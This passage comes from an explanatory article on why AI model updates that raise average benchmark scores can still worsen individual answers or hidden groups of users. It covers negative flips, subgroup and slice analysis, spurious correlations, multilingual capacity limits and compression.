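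They then checked the whole procedure on data with no real change. For every question, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, shuffled the version labels and ran the classification again, 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the share of "reliably changed" questions was 0.0% in all nine comparisons, so noise alone almost never produces a finding. Some individual questions may still be misclassified, because the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows a few false findings among many real ones.

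From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, all three averages rose:

| | SuperGPQA | Omni-MATH hard | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 100 | 300 |
| GPT-5.4 accuracy | 63.4% | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.5 accuracy | 65.7% | 53.0% | 64.6% |
| Change in points, before rounding | +2.3 | +7.3 | +1.9 |
| Reliably improved | 8.2% | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| Reliably regressed | 5.0% | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| Practically equivalent | 77.0% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
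| Inconclusive | 9.8% | 18.0% | 24.7% |

"Practically equivalent" means that the 95% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within 20 points of zero. On IFBench, 34 prompts reliably improved and 25 reliably regressed, but the average rose by only 1.9 points. The next upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the SuperGPQA average by 1.4 points but lowered the mathematics and IFBench averages by about 4 points each. Even so, 9.0% of the mathematics problems and 6.7% of the IFBench prompts reliably improved.

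These shares do not describe ordinary use. Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks and kept only those where some model got at least 35% of the sampled questions right between 10% and 90% of the time. MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, was excluded because only 7% of its questions met that standard. A question that both a model and its successor always get right can't flip, and much of what people ask may be of that kind. The study also covers only one company's models. Its mathematics figure rests on six problems out of 100, so the true share for mathematics could plausibly be from 2% to 13%.

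Most developers run each question only once or a few times. Xu and Wu simulated this by drawing one answer per model at random. Of the 202 reliable regressions in the nine comparisons, 87 showed up as negative flips. The draws produced 175 negative flips in total, so only about half were reliable regressions.

### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Programs score IFBench answers in two ways. The strict check uses the answer as the model wrote it, while the loose check first removes certain formatting differences. Under strict scoring, the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the average by 3.9 points, from 64.6% to 60.7%. Under loose scoring, the average stayed at about 69.7%, falling by 0.04 points. Nearly all of the average loss therefore came from formatting differences that the loose check removes.

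Chen and colleagues found a more extreme case in 2023. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. With the marks removed, 70% of the June version's answers passed the tests, up from 52% for the earlier version.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on the user. Someone reading the answer in a chat window may not notice the formatting, but if a company's software passes the answer straight to another program, its product may stop working even though the model has become better at programming.

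The cost of an answer can also rise much more for some users than for others. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a piece of text. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol used 13% more tokens than GPT-5.5 at the median request and 68% more at the 95th percentile. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that before the launch the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases in which usage was much higher.

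### Predicting which answers will get worse

If a developer could tell which requests an upgrade is likely to harm, it could send them to the old model or to a person. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for such a warning sign in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Negative flips, where the old model was right and the new one is wrong, were common even when the average rose a lot. Google's Gemma 2 scored 14.2 points higher on MMLU-Pro than Gemma 1.1, but it got 217 of the 880 questions wrong that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. That is 25% of the old model's correct answers, or 7% of all 3,000 questions. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the flips may be lucky guesses by the old model that the new one didn't repeat.

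The simplest signal is the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Another is how much more probable that answer is under the new model than under the old one. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random question that stayed correct. Guessing would score 50%.

On MMLU-Pro, confidence achieved 82% to 85% in the five main updates. On harder mathematics and on programming, comparing the two versions often added information, but no signal worked best on every test. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works well on multiple-choice questions because the result depends on one choice, whereas a program written fluently and with high confidence can fail because of a mistake anywhere in it. The programming results rest on few cases, since one of the two tests had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

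All these figures assume that someone knows which questions the old model got right. A company serving live users generally doesn't know this, and without it the result for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 59% and 63%. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In the best of three cases, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, comparing the versions brought no net gain, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment would probably do worse.

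### Models that grade search results

Negative flips also affect models that judge other systems. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the instructions fixed, replaced the model with newer versions and compared the grades with human grades on two collections.

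With a single prompt called UMBRELA, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other. Yu and colleagues report a negative flip rate of 28.0%, which they describe as the share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades that GPT-5 Mini got wrong. But it must be a share of all grades, because losing 28% of the correct ones would have lowered agreement by at most 17 points, and it fell by 20 to 22. On this reading, GPT-5 Mini got wrong almost half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had right.

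Yu and colleagues' second method, EXAM, has the model check each passage against a list of questions. With this method, the same upgrade raised agreement on both collections, by 6.1 and 1.0 points, but 11.5% of the grades flipped from right to wrong. With UMBRELA, upgrading Gemini Flash Lite from version 3.1 to 3.5 also raised agreement on both collections, while 5.7% of the grades flipped from right to wrong. The smallest rate they highlight is 2.3%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Some of that may be noise. They repeated the Gemini Flash runs three times and average agreement hardly moved, but individual grades can change in both directions without moving the average.

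To find what had gone wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new models' reasoning across the Gemini Flash versions, and they checked 50 of its diagnoses by hand. In 31% of the UMBRELA cases, the newer model had given too much weight to one keyword or detail. In 18% of the EXAM cases, its reasoning was sound but its final score contradicted that reasoning.

Developers use similar judges to score chat models. If they upgrade the judge between two tests, a group's score can change even though the model serving that group hasn't.

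### From lost answers to a group's loss

None of these flip rates shows that any group of people is worse off. For a group that asks its own mix of questions, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (share improved × average gain) − (share regressed × average loss),

where both shares refer to the group's questions only. If the regressions are spread evenly over everyone's questions, every group has the same balance of gains and losses as the whole, and every group benefits when the average rises. A group loses when the regressions cluster in what it asks.

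Suppose that an upgrade fixes 100 of 1,000 questions and breaks 60, so that accuracy rises by 4 points. One group of users asks 50 of the 1,000 questions. If the changes are spread evenly, 5 of the group's questions improve and 3 get worse, so its accuracy also rises by 4 points. But if the group's 50 questions include 5 of the fixed ones and 20 of the broken ones, its accuracy falls by 30 points, even though overall accuracy still rises by 4.

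Some clustering happens by luck. If the fixed and broken questions in this example were distributed at random, nearly one in five sets of 50 questions would still contain more losses than gains, so a group's apparent loss needs to be retested on new questions. The exception is a customer who sends the same prompt thousands of times a day, because a single negative flip on that prompt accounts for their entire loss and gains on other questions can't offset it.

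Cacioli found signs that gains and losses cluster by subject. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 across 2,000 questions, and reliable gains outnumbered losses in economics, physics and psychology. In law, there were four gains for every five losses. Llama 3.1 had about two gains for every three losses in physics. The evidence for the Llama pair is weaker because its reported gains and losses add up to 426 questions in one place and 591 in another. The ratios for both pairs also leave out the size of each change, so they suggest a fall in accuracy but don't measure it. The questions that changed for Llama were almost unrelated to those that changed for Qwen, so one update's losses are a poor guide to where the next update will do harm.

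Xu and Wu's results include one possible case in a newer model. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on SuperGPQA's medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1% while the benchmark's average rose. There were only 57 medical questions, so two changing from always right to always wrong would be enough to explain the fall. Medical accuracy then rose to 74.4% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Language is more likely to cause lasting clusters, since a person who writes only in Swahili asks every question in Swahili.

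## Can the best model on average be worse for a group nobody labelled?

A developer can score Swahili questions separately because they are easy to identify, but other groups have no label to sort by. A medical diagnosis often covers several kinds of case that look different and carry different risks, and a model may do well on the common kind and badly on a rarer one. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

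One of their examples is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. They tested an existing model on a public collection of chest X-rays and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain means a doctor has already found and treated the problem, so these patients are usually out of danger, whereas an untreated collapse can kill. About 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated.

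This is a gap within one model, but an update could turn it into a hidden loss. Suppose a new version caught 5 percentage points more of the cases with a drain and 15 points fewer of the cases without one. Its overall detection rate would rise by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15 = 1 point. Nobody could have seen the loss in this collection until a radiologist labelled the drains in the test images.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such subtypes. In the first, experts decide in advance which subtypes matter and label them. These labels showed that a model that caught 98.1% of hip fractures caught only 90.0% of the subtle ones, but this method misses any subtype the experts didn't think of. In the second, experts look for a pattern in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes to stand out. In the third,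 software groups similar images and flags the groups with many errors. A simple clustering method worked fairly well on the chest X-rays, with drains in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, it failed to separate the images with metal hardware, which made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

### Accuracy on the line

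A large study seemed to suggest that a model with a better average is better for everybody, in which case hidden groups wouldn't matter when choosing between versions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on in-distribution data, which came from the same source as the training data, and on out-of-distribution data, which came from somewhere else, such as wildlife cameras in new places. On most of the data sets, models that did better in-distribution also did better out-of-distribution, and the results lay close to a straight line once the researchers had stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. For several image collections, the line explained more than 99% of the variation between models. On satellite images, the pattern held even for accuracy in the worst-served region of the world.

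Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On slides of breast tissue from a new hospital, models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that the line can slope downwards, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. This happened on the same tissue slides and, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this pattern because they compared too narrow a range of models. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for the same length of time, the downward slope disappeared from their own results.

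Whether the line holds seems to depend on the training data. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six data sets with known majority and minority groups. Three of the six contained a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer for most training examples but fails for some groups. For example, most of the cats were indoors and most of the dogs outdoors. On these three, within a certain range, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority. The other three had a rare minority but no such pattern, and models with a higher average also tended to do better on the minority. A rising average is therefore more reassuring for a group that is only rare than for one that doesn't fit a pattern in the training data.

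Wrong labels can make the problem worse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region gave a misleading clue to the answer. When the researchers also corrupted many of the labels and the models memorised the errors, models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on new data. When the labels were correct, or training stopped before the models memorised the errors, the two accuracies tended to rise together. The share of corrupted labels was very high, so ordinary data may not show this pattern.

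### How OODSelect works

Liang and colleagues already knew which group to check. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for groups without using group labels. Their method, OODSelect, takes many models trained on the same familiar data and records how accurate each one is on familiar test data and which new examples it gets right. It then looks for a set of new examples on which the models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse.

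Write aᵢ for the accuracy of model i on familiar data. Let Zᵢⱼ be 1 if model i gets new example j right and 0 if it doesn't, and let sⱼ be 1 if example j is in the subset. For a subset of S examples, the accuracy of model i is

bᵢ(s) = (Zᵢ₁s₁ + Zᵢ₂s₂ + … + Zᵢdsd) / S,

where d is the number of new examples. OODSelect looks for the subset that makes the correlation between a and b as low as possible, after applying the same stretching of the scale as Miller and colleagues. A correlation of 1 means that the models lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means a falling line. An example that only the weaker models get right pulls the correlation down, so the search tends to include it.

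There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore lets each sⱼ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values in small steps to minimise

corr(a, b(s)) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)².

The second term penalises subsets of the wrong size, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is.

In the chest X-ray study, 1,800 models learned from four collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and were then tested on 71,433 images from another institution. The correlation was 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). The paper's detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of the same size and −0.83 for one of 50,000, so the exact figure is uncertain, but all three values are negative.

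The table below, based on the detailed results, shows the largest subset on which the correlation is −0.3 or lower, the threshold Salaudeen and colleagues use to count it as negative. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| New data | Correlation on all examples | Examples in subset | Share of total | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
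|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife (Terra Incognita) | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
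| Sketches (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Terra Incognita is a set of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with one location held back as the new data. On a smaller subset of 1,000 images, the correlation was −0.77. The images OODSelect chose included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those it left out looked more like the training photographs, with the animal centred and in daylight.

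The evidence for PACS is weak. The search found a negative correlation on only 250 of the 3,929 sketches used as new data, with a standard error of 0.17. The rank correlation on those 250 sketches was positive, as it was for the slides from hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, which is true for the chest X-rays but not for these two subsets. They also accept that some data sets may contain no subset with a negative correlation. In their preprint, they write that the positive pattern is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the abstract of the published version they write only that it "can be" one.

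### Would any search find a bad subset?

With enough images to choose from, a search might find a bad subset by luck. Suppose every model guessed at random on every image. On roughly half of the images, the better models would be right less often than the weaker ones, and a subset of those images would have a strongly negative correlation. But this chance pattern would vanish with new models.

Salaudeen and colleagues tested for this by splitting the models, using 60% to choose the subset, 20% to tune the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Models with related designs might still be right by chance on the same examples, so they also chose subsets with one family of models and tested them on another. The negative correlation on chest X-rays weakened but remained. Random subsets of at least 5,000 chest X-rays had correlations of about 0.85, almost the same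 as the full set, so taking a subset does not in itself reverse the pattern.

Another possible explanation is that the images in the subset are difficult or have the wrong label. Wrong labels are a particular concern because a better model is more likely to give a different label. To address this in an earlier search, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, kept only images that a separate, strong model classified correctly. They still found 1,000 everyday images on which accuracy fell by about 20% as the models' ordinary accuracy rose from 60% to 80%.

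Salaudeen and colleagues instead compared their subsets with the images that models most often misclassified. They describe the correlations on these images as close to zero, but their detailed results include values as low as −0.44 on chest X-rays and −0.51 on the slides from hospital 5. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect on small subsets. It can't explain the effect on large ones, since the 55,000 most-misclassified chest X-rays had a correlation of 0.84. Wrong labels may still contribute, because a mislabelled image isn't necessarily among those that models most often misclassify.

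All of these controls use new models on the same images. To show that the subset represents a type of patient, someone would have to describe that type, collect new images of it and find the same pattern. The chest X-ray data provide a starting point for that description. In the selected subset, 68% of images fell into a category of pleural conditions, compared with 61% of all images, and the mix of sex and race also differed significantly. These differences describe who is in the subset, but they don't measure how accuracy changed for everyone with a pleural condition.

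The pattern also depends on how the models learned. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that match images with text, which they had not trained on the familiar data. For these models, accuracy on the familiar data and accuracy on the selected subsets rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 for chest X-rays. They caution that this doesn't prove robustness, because either both sets were new to the models or the models had seen both in training. In Kaplun and colleagues' study, models first trained on larger image collections also did better on the 1,000 difficult images as their ordinary accuracy rose. The pattern may therefore carry over only partly to today's large general-purpose models.

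### Is the best model really the worst?

Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A negative correlation between models' scores on familiar data and their scores on a subset of the new data doesn't show that the best model is the worst on that subset. Suppose five models score 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data and 65%, 61%, 58%, 50% and 60% on the subset. The correlation is −0.60, but the best model comes third out of five on the subset. A researcher has to look at that model's score on the subset to find out whether it is the worst there.

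The correlation also doesn't measure how much anyone loses. If a better model loses 1 point of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains 10 points on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points. If this happened consistently, the correlation on the larger part would be negative, even though each patient in it would face only a slightly higher risk of error.

The size of the subset can also overstate how many people are worse off. Adding images that every model gets right doesn't change which models do better, so it hardly affects the correlation. A subset of 55,000 could contain 50,000 such images and 5,000 on which better models make more mistakes. The correlation could then be close to −1 even though the choice of model made no difference to 91% of the patients in it. So the finding that better models do worse on a subset of 77% could hold even if far fewer people were worse off.

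These results also come from comparing many separately trained models, whereas an update replaces one model with another. Such a subset may still help a hospital decide where to look, but the hospital has to test the old and new versions on it to know whether an update hurt those patients.

### The worst-served fraction of users

Another approach does not try to name the group at all. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate how badly a model could serve any group that makes up at least a given fraction α of the population:

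W = the highest mean loss in any group with a share of at least α.

Loss measures error, so a higher loss is worse. The worst possible group is the people with the highest losses, because including anyone with a lower loss would lower the group's mean. W is therefore the mean loss of the worst-served fraction α.

Suppose that ten users have the error rates below and that α is 20%, or two users.

| | Users 1–8 | User 9 | User 10 | Average | Worst-served 20% |
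|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% each | 30% | 30% | 14% | 30% |
| New version | 5% each | 40% | 50% | 13% | 45% |

The average error rate falls by 1 point, but the error rate for the worst-served fifth of users rises by 15 points. A developer could find this increase without knowing what users 9 and 10 have in common.

Choosing α may be hard, so Li and colleagues also let a developer start with the highest acceptable error rate and calculate the smallest size at which no group's error rate can exceed it. If the limit is 25% and groups contain only whole users, that size is three users under the old version and four under the new one.

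Nobody knows a user's true error rate, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore fit a second model that predicts the loss from chosen attributes, such as age, race or the length of a prompt. They average the highest predictions and correct for the second model's errors. In one example, they studied a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than either attribute alone suggested. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set α to 5%, the share of the smallest of these groups.

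The measure can be too pessimistic if its attributes are too detailed. Suppose ten users ask one question each, everyone has an 80% chance of a right answer, and two users happen to get wrong ones. If the worst group can be any two people, its error rate is 100%, although the model serves everyone equally well. More generally, when each answer is right or wrong and the average error rate is e, the result is e/α, up to a maximum of 100%. It then depends only on the average, so it can't reveal a hidden group. If the attribute is language instead, and each of two languages has five users and one wrong answer, the worst error rate is 20%, the same as the average.

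Comparing the measure between versions can also miss a loss, because the worst-served people may change. Suppose an update to the old version in the table raises the error rates of users 1 and 2 from 10% to 30%, lowers those of users 9 and 10 from 30% to 10%, and lowers everyone else's to 5%. The average falls to 11% and the worst-served fifth stays at 30%, but the error rates of users 1 and 2 have tripled. A developer can detect this loss by ranking users by the change in their error rate. The fifth with the worst changes then shows a rise of 20 points.

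### Tools that search for failing slices

A slice is a set of examples that share some characteristic, and slice discovery means searching for slices on which a model does badly. The oldest tools use recorded information, known as metadata. They try combinations such as "woman, over 64, scanned at hospital B" and report those with many errors. The results are easy to understand, and a developer can collect more data on the groups they identify. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that such tools can't detect anything that hospital records leave out, such as subtle differences between the images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also notes that the important failures in medical imaging don't always match the metadata that developers have.

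Other tools look for clusters of similar examples on which the model makes many errors. They find these clusters using embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces for each example so that similar examples get similar numbers. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used embeddings that also cover text, so it could suggest a description of each slice. The researchers tested it on 1,235 cases in which they knew the failing slice, drawn from everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the right slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. It gave the slice exactly the right name in 35% of cases.

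A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no group does badly. The search may fail because training teaches networks to ignore details that seem irrelevant to the task, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* explains, so the embeddings may not contain the difference that matters. Clusters can also be hard to interpret because, as *GH-ESD* (Zhang et al., 2025) notes, they often correspond to regions in the network's internal representation rather than to concepts people understand. Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe the examples that OODSelect chose, but the descriptions were unreliable. One suggested description for a set of everyday photographs was "x-ray or radiographic".

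People can help by checking a few examples. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes software that picks out errors that seem to belong together and asks an annotator whether they do. On several slices of online comments, this reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ranks the slices it finds, because some are only noise, and gives less weight to very small ones. That reduces time spent on false alarms, but it could push a real loss in a tiny group to the bottom of the list.

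OODSelect looks for examples on which better models do worse, so it has to compare many models, whereas a slice tool can work with one. Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per data set, which is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large chat models. They didn't find the negative correlations when they instead selected the new images whose embeddings were farthest from the familiar data, so unusual examples are not necessarily the ones on which better models do worse.

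Most slice tools also look for the wrong thing when a developer is checking an update. Domino, for example, defines a failing slice as one on which accuracy is lower than on the other examples by a set margin, which was 10 points in its tests with trained models. If an update lowers a slice's accuracy from 95% to 85% while the other examples reach 86%, the slice is only 1 point behind, too little for Domino to report it. Searching for clusters of negative flips would be a better way to find this loss. *CASPER* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by using slices to decide what to retest first after a change to a system built on a language model.

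## What in training makes a gain for most users cost a minority?

Most models learn by average-loss training, which adjusts a model to minimize its mean error over all the training examples. A small group counts for little in this mean, just as it does in an average score. This explains how training can reduce the mean error while a small group does worse, but not why that group does worse. Something must also link the majority's gain to the minority's loss. Many of the experiments on this question report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy of any group. If it falls by 10 points, at least one group has lost 10 points or more, because the group that is now worst used to score at least as high as the old minimum. If it rises, some groups may still have lost accuracy.

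### A shortcut that suits the majority

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds and trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background is spuriously correlated with the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, show a waterbird on land.

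A standard image network trained to minimize average loss was 97.3% accurate on new images with the same mix, but only 60.0% accurate on the worst group. If that group was the waterbirds on land, its mistakes lowered the average by about half a point. A developer who looked at the average would have had little reason to fix them.

Learning the shortcut can raise the average score. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a simplified kind of model, there is a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and doing well on data that resemble the training data. A new version could therefore raise its benchmark score by relying more on the background.

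The network in the Waterbirds experiment correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, including the waterbirds on land. It had memorised the exceptions, which doesn't help with new images. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that when a model is large enough to fit every training example, training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. Suppose the background is misleading in 5% of 4,800 images and the bird is hard to make out in 10%. A model that relies on the background has to memorise 240 images, and one that relies on the bird has to memorise 480, so training favours the model that relies on the background.

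If the background misled in half of the images, a model relying on it would have to memorise 2,400 of them, so it would do better to rely on the bird. In simulations with equal numbers of typical and exceptional cases, large models did better on the worst group than any small model did. Exact balance may not be necessary. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of a simplified model for 117,649 different mixes of four groups in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*. With equal groups, the mean of the four accuracies was 92.1%. A tenth of the mixes reached about 91.8% or more, including some that were far from balanced.

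### Do larger models rely on shortcuts more?

Sagawa and colleagues also tested the effect of model size, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the smallest group, at under 1% of the training images. As the researchers widened the network, the average error fell, but the error for the worst-performing group rose from 25.6% to over 60%, so at least one group's error increased by more than 34 percentage points.

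The experiment shows that enlarging a model can undo the benefit of weighting for small groups, but not that enlarging an ordinarily trained model harms them. The researchers had weighted the training examples so that every group counted equally, which helped the worst-performing group when the network was small. A large network fits every training example almost perfectly, and multiplying a loss near zero by a large weight still gives a number near zero, so the weights stop making a difference. With ordinary average-loss training, the worst-performing group did badly at every network size.

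Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied average-loss training in more detail and found no such harm. They varied the depth and width of several kinds of network on images and text. Larger networks trained from scratch did about as well on the worst group as smaller ones. Among networks first trained on other data, the larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a set of sentence pairs. On Waterbirds, a 152-layer network had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one, though size made little difference on CelebA.

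A newer study is less reassuring. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. In addition to CelebA, they used UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. Each picture contains two possible shortcuts, the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. In 26 comparisons, only the size of the model's image network differed:

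| | Mean change with a larger model | Comparisons up | Comparisons down |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

The larger version of SigLIP 2, a Google model, scored 83.5% on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, compared with 81.3% for the smaller version. But its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was only 52.0%, compared with 77.6% for the smaller version.

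The mean of −4.22 combines model families that behaved differently. The 26 comparisons come from 11 sets of matched models, with up to six from a single set. From the smallest to the largest model in each set, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars fell in all five SigLIP sets. In the other six sets, it rose four times, stayed the same once and fell once, by 45.6 points. The SigLIP models also share a training collection that none of the others used, so either their design or their data could explain the difference.

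Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps when the context is right. Across all 194 models, size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 on pictures where both clues matched the car, and at 0.16 where both were misleading. Larger models therefore gained less reliably on the misleading pictures, though the positive correlation means they did not generally do worse.

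### Competition for capacity

Improving a model for one group can make it worse for another even when there is no shortcut. The model stores what it has learned in a fixed number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the two groups may need different values for the same parameters. For example, adding languages to a language model of fixed size can lower its results in each of them, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

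Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models on 252 languages. To make the results comparable, they estimated how much text in a single language would have produced an equally good model of that language. For languages with a billion tokens of text, adding a billion tokens from ten other languages had the same effect in their largest models as deleting 63% of the original text, and in their smallest models as deleting 88%. For languages with only a million tokens, the added text helped at best as much as a third more text in the same language.

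Here the large languages lost and the small ones gained, the reverse of what happened with Waterbirds. The model has little text from which to learn a small language, so what it learns from other languages can help more than sharing capacity with them hurts. But adding a billion tokens of other languages made performance worse on languages with ten million tokens, except in the largest models. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found that some small languages, such as Urdu and Pashto, interfered with every other language in the study.

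*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) found that when models that read text as images learned more languages, results in the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks, even though the data and computing time for each language stayed constant. Adding languages often reduces the training each existing language gets, which could explain such losses without any competition for parameters, but the experiment rules out that explanation for these models.

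*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports a similar decline in a model that converts informal spelling into standard spelling. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40% even though each added language brought more training data. It fell by about 52% when the total amount of data stayed fixed. The experiment can't separate the effect of having too few parameters from the effect of interference between languages.

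Longpre and colleagues trained models on different numbers of languages and fitted a formula to the results:

L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β.

L is the loss in one language, K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of text per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The two exponents on K are estimated at φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If K quadruples while N and D stay the same, the middle term grows by about 16%, because more languages share the parameters. The last term shrinks by about 5%, because training on each language helps the model learn the others. Adding languages will therefore make a model worse in each language if it is short of parameters, but may make it better if it is mainly short of text.

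The evidence is less clear on which languages compete most. Longpre and colleagues found that languages with the same script interfered with each other less, but in the pixel models, adding a language reduced performance on the original four by about the same amount whether or not it shared a script with them. In Chang and colleagues' study, adding similar languages helped small languages most but harmed large languages slightly more than adding dissimilar ones did.

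Competition between languages for a model's capacity may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meaning has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The proof is about how a model could arrange its representations. The losses the paper measured in real models depended on the data, computing time and evaluation method.

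### Compression and privacy noise

Developers often compress a finished model to make it cheaper to run. Pruning removes the parameters that seem to matter least, and quantisation stores each parameter with fewer digits. A parameter that is useful only for a rare language or an unusual case has little effect on the average loss, so a method that ranks parameters by that effect tends to remove it early.

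Suppose a new model scores 2 points higher than its predecessor for every user, and compressing it then lowers the score by 30 points for 1% of users. The compressed model still scores 1.7 points higher than its predecessor on average, but 28 points lower for those users.

Privacy protection can have a similar effect. Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single training example can change a model much. In ordinary training, each example pulls the parameters in the direction that would reduce its own loss. The usual private method limits the strength of each pull to a cap C and then adds random noise, with a typical size of σC, to the sum. If n examples pull at full strength in the same direction, the ratio of their signal to the noise is

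nC / σC = n / σ.

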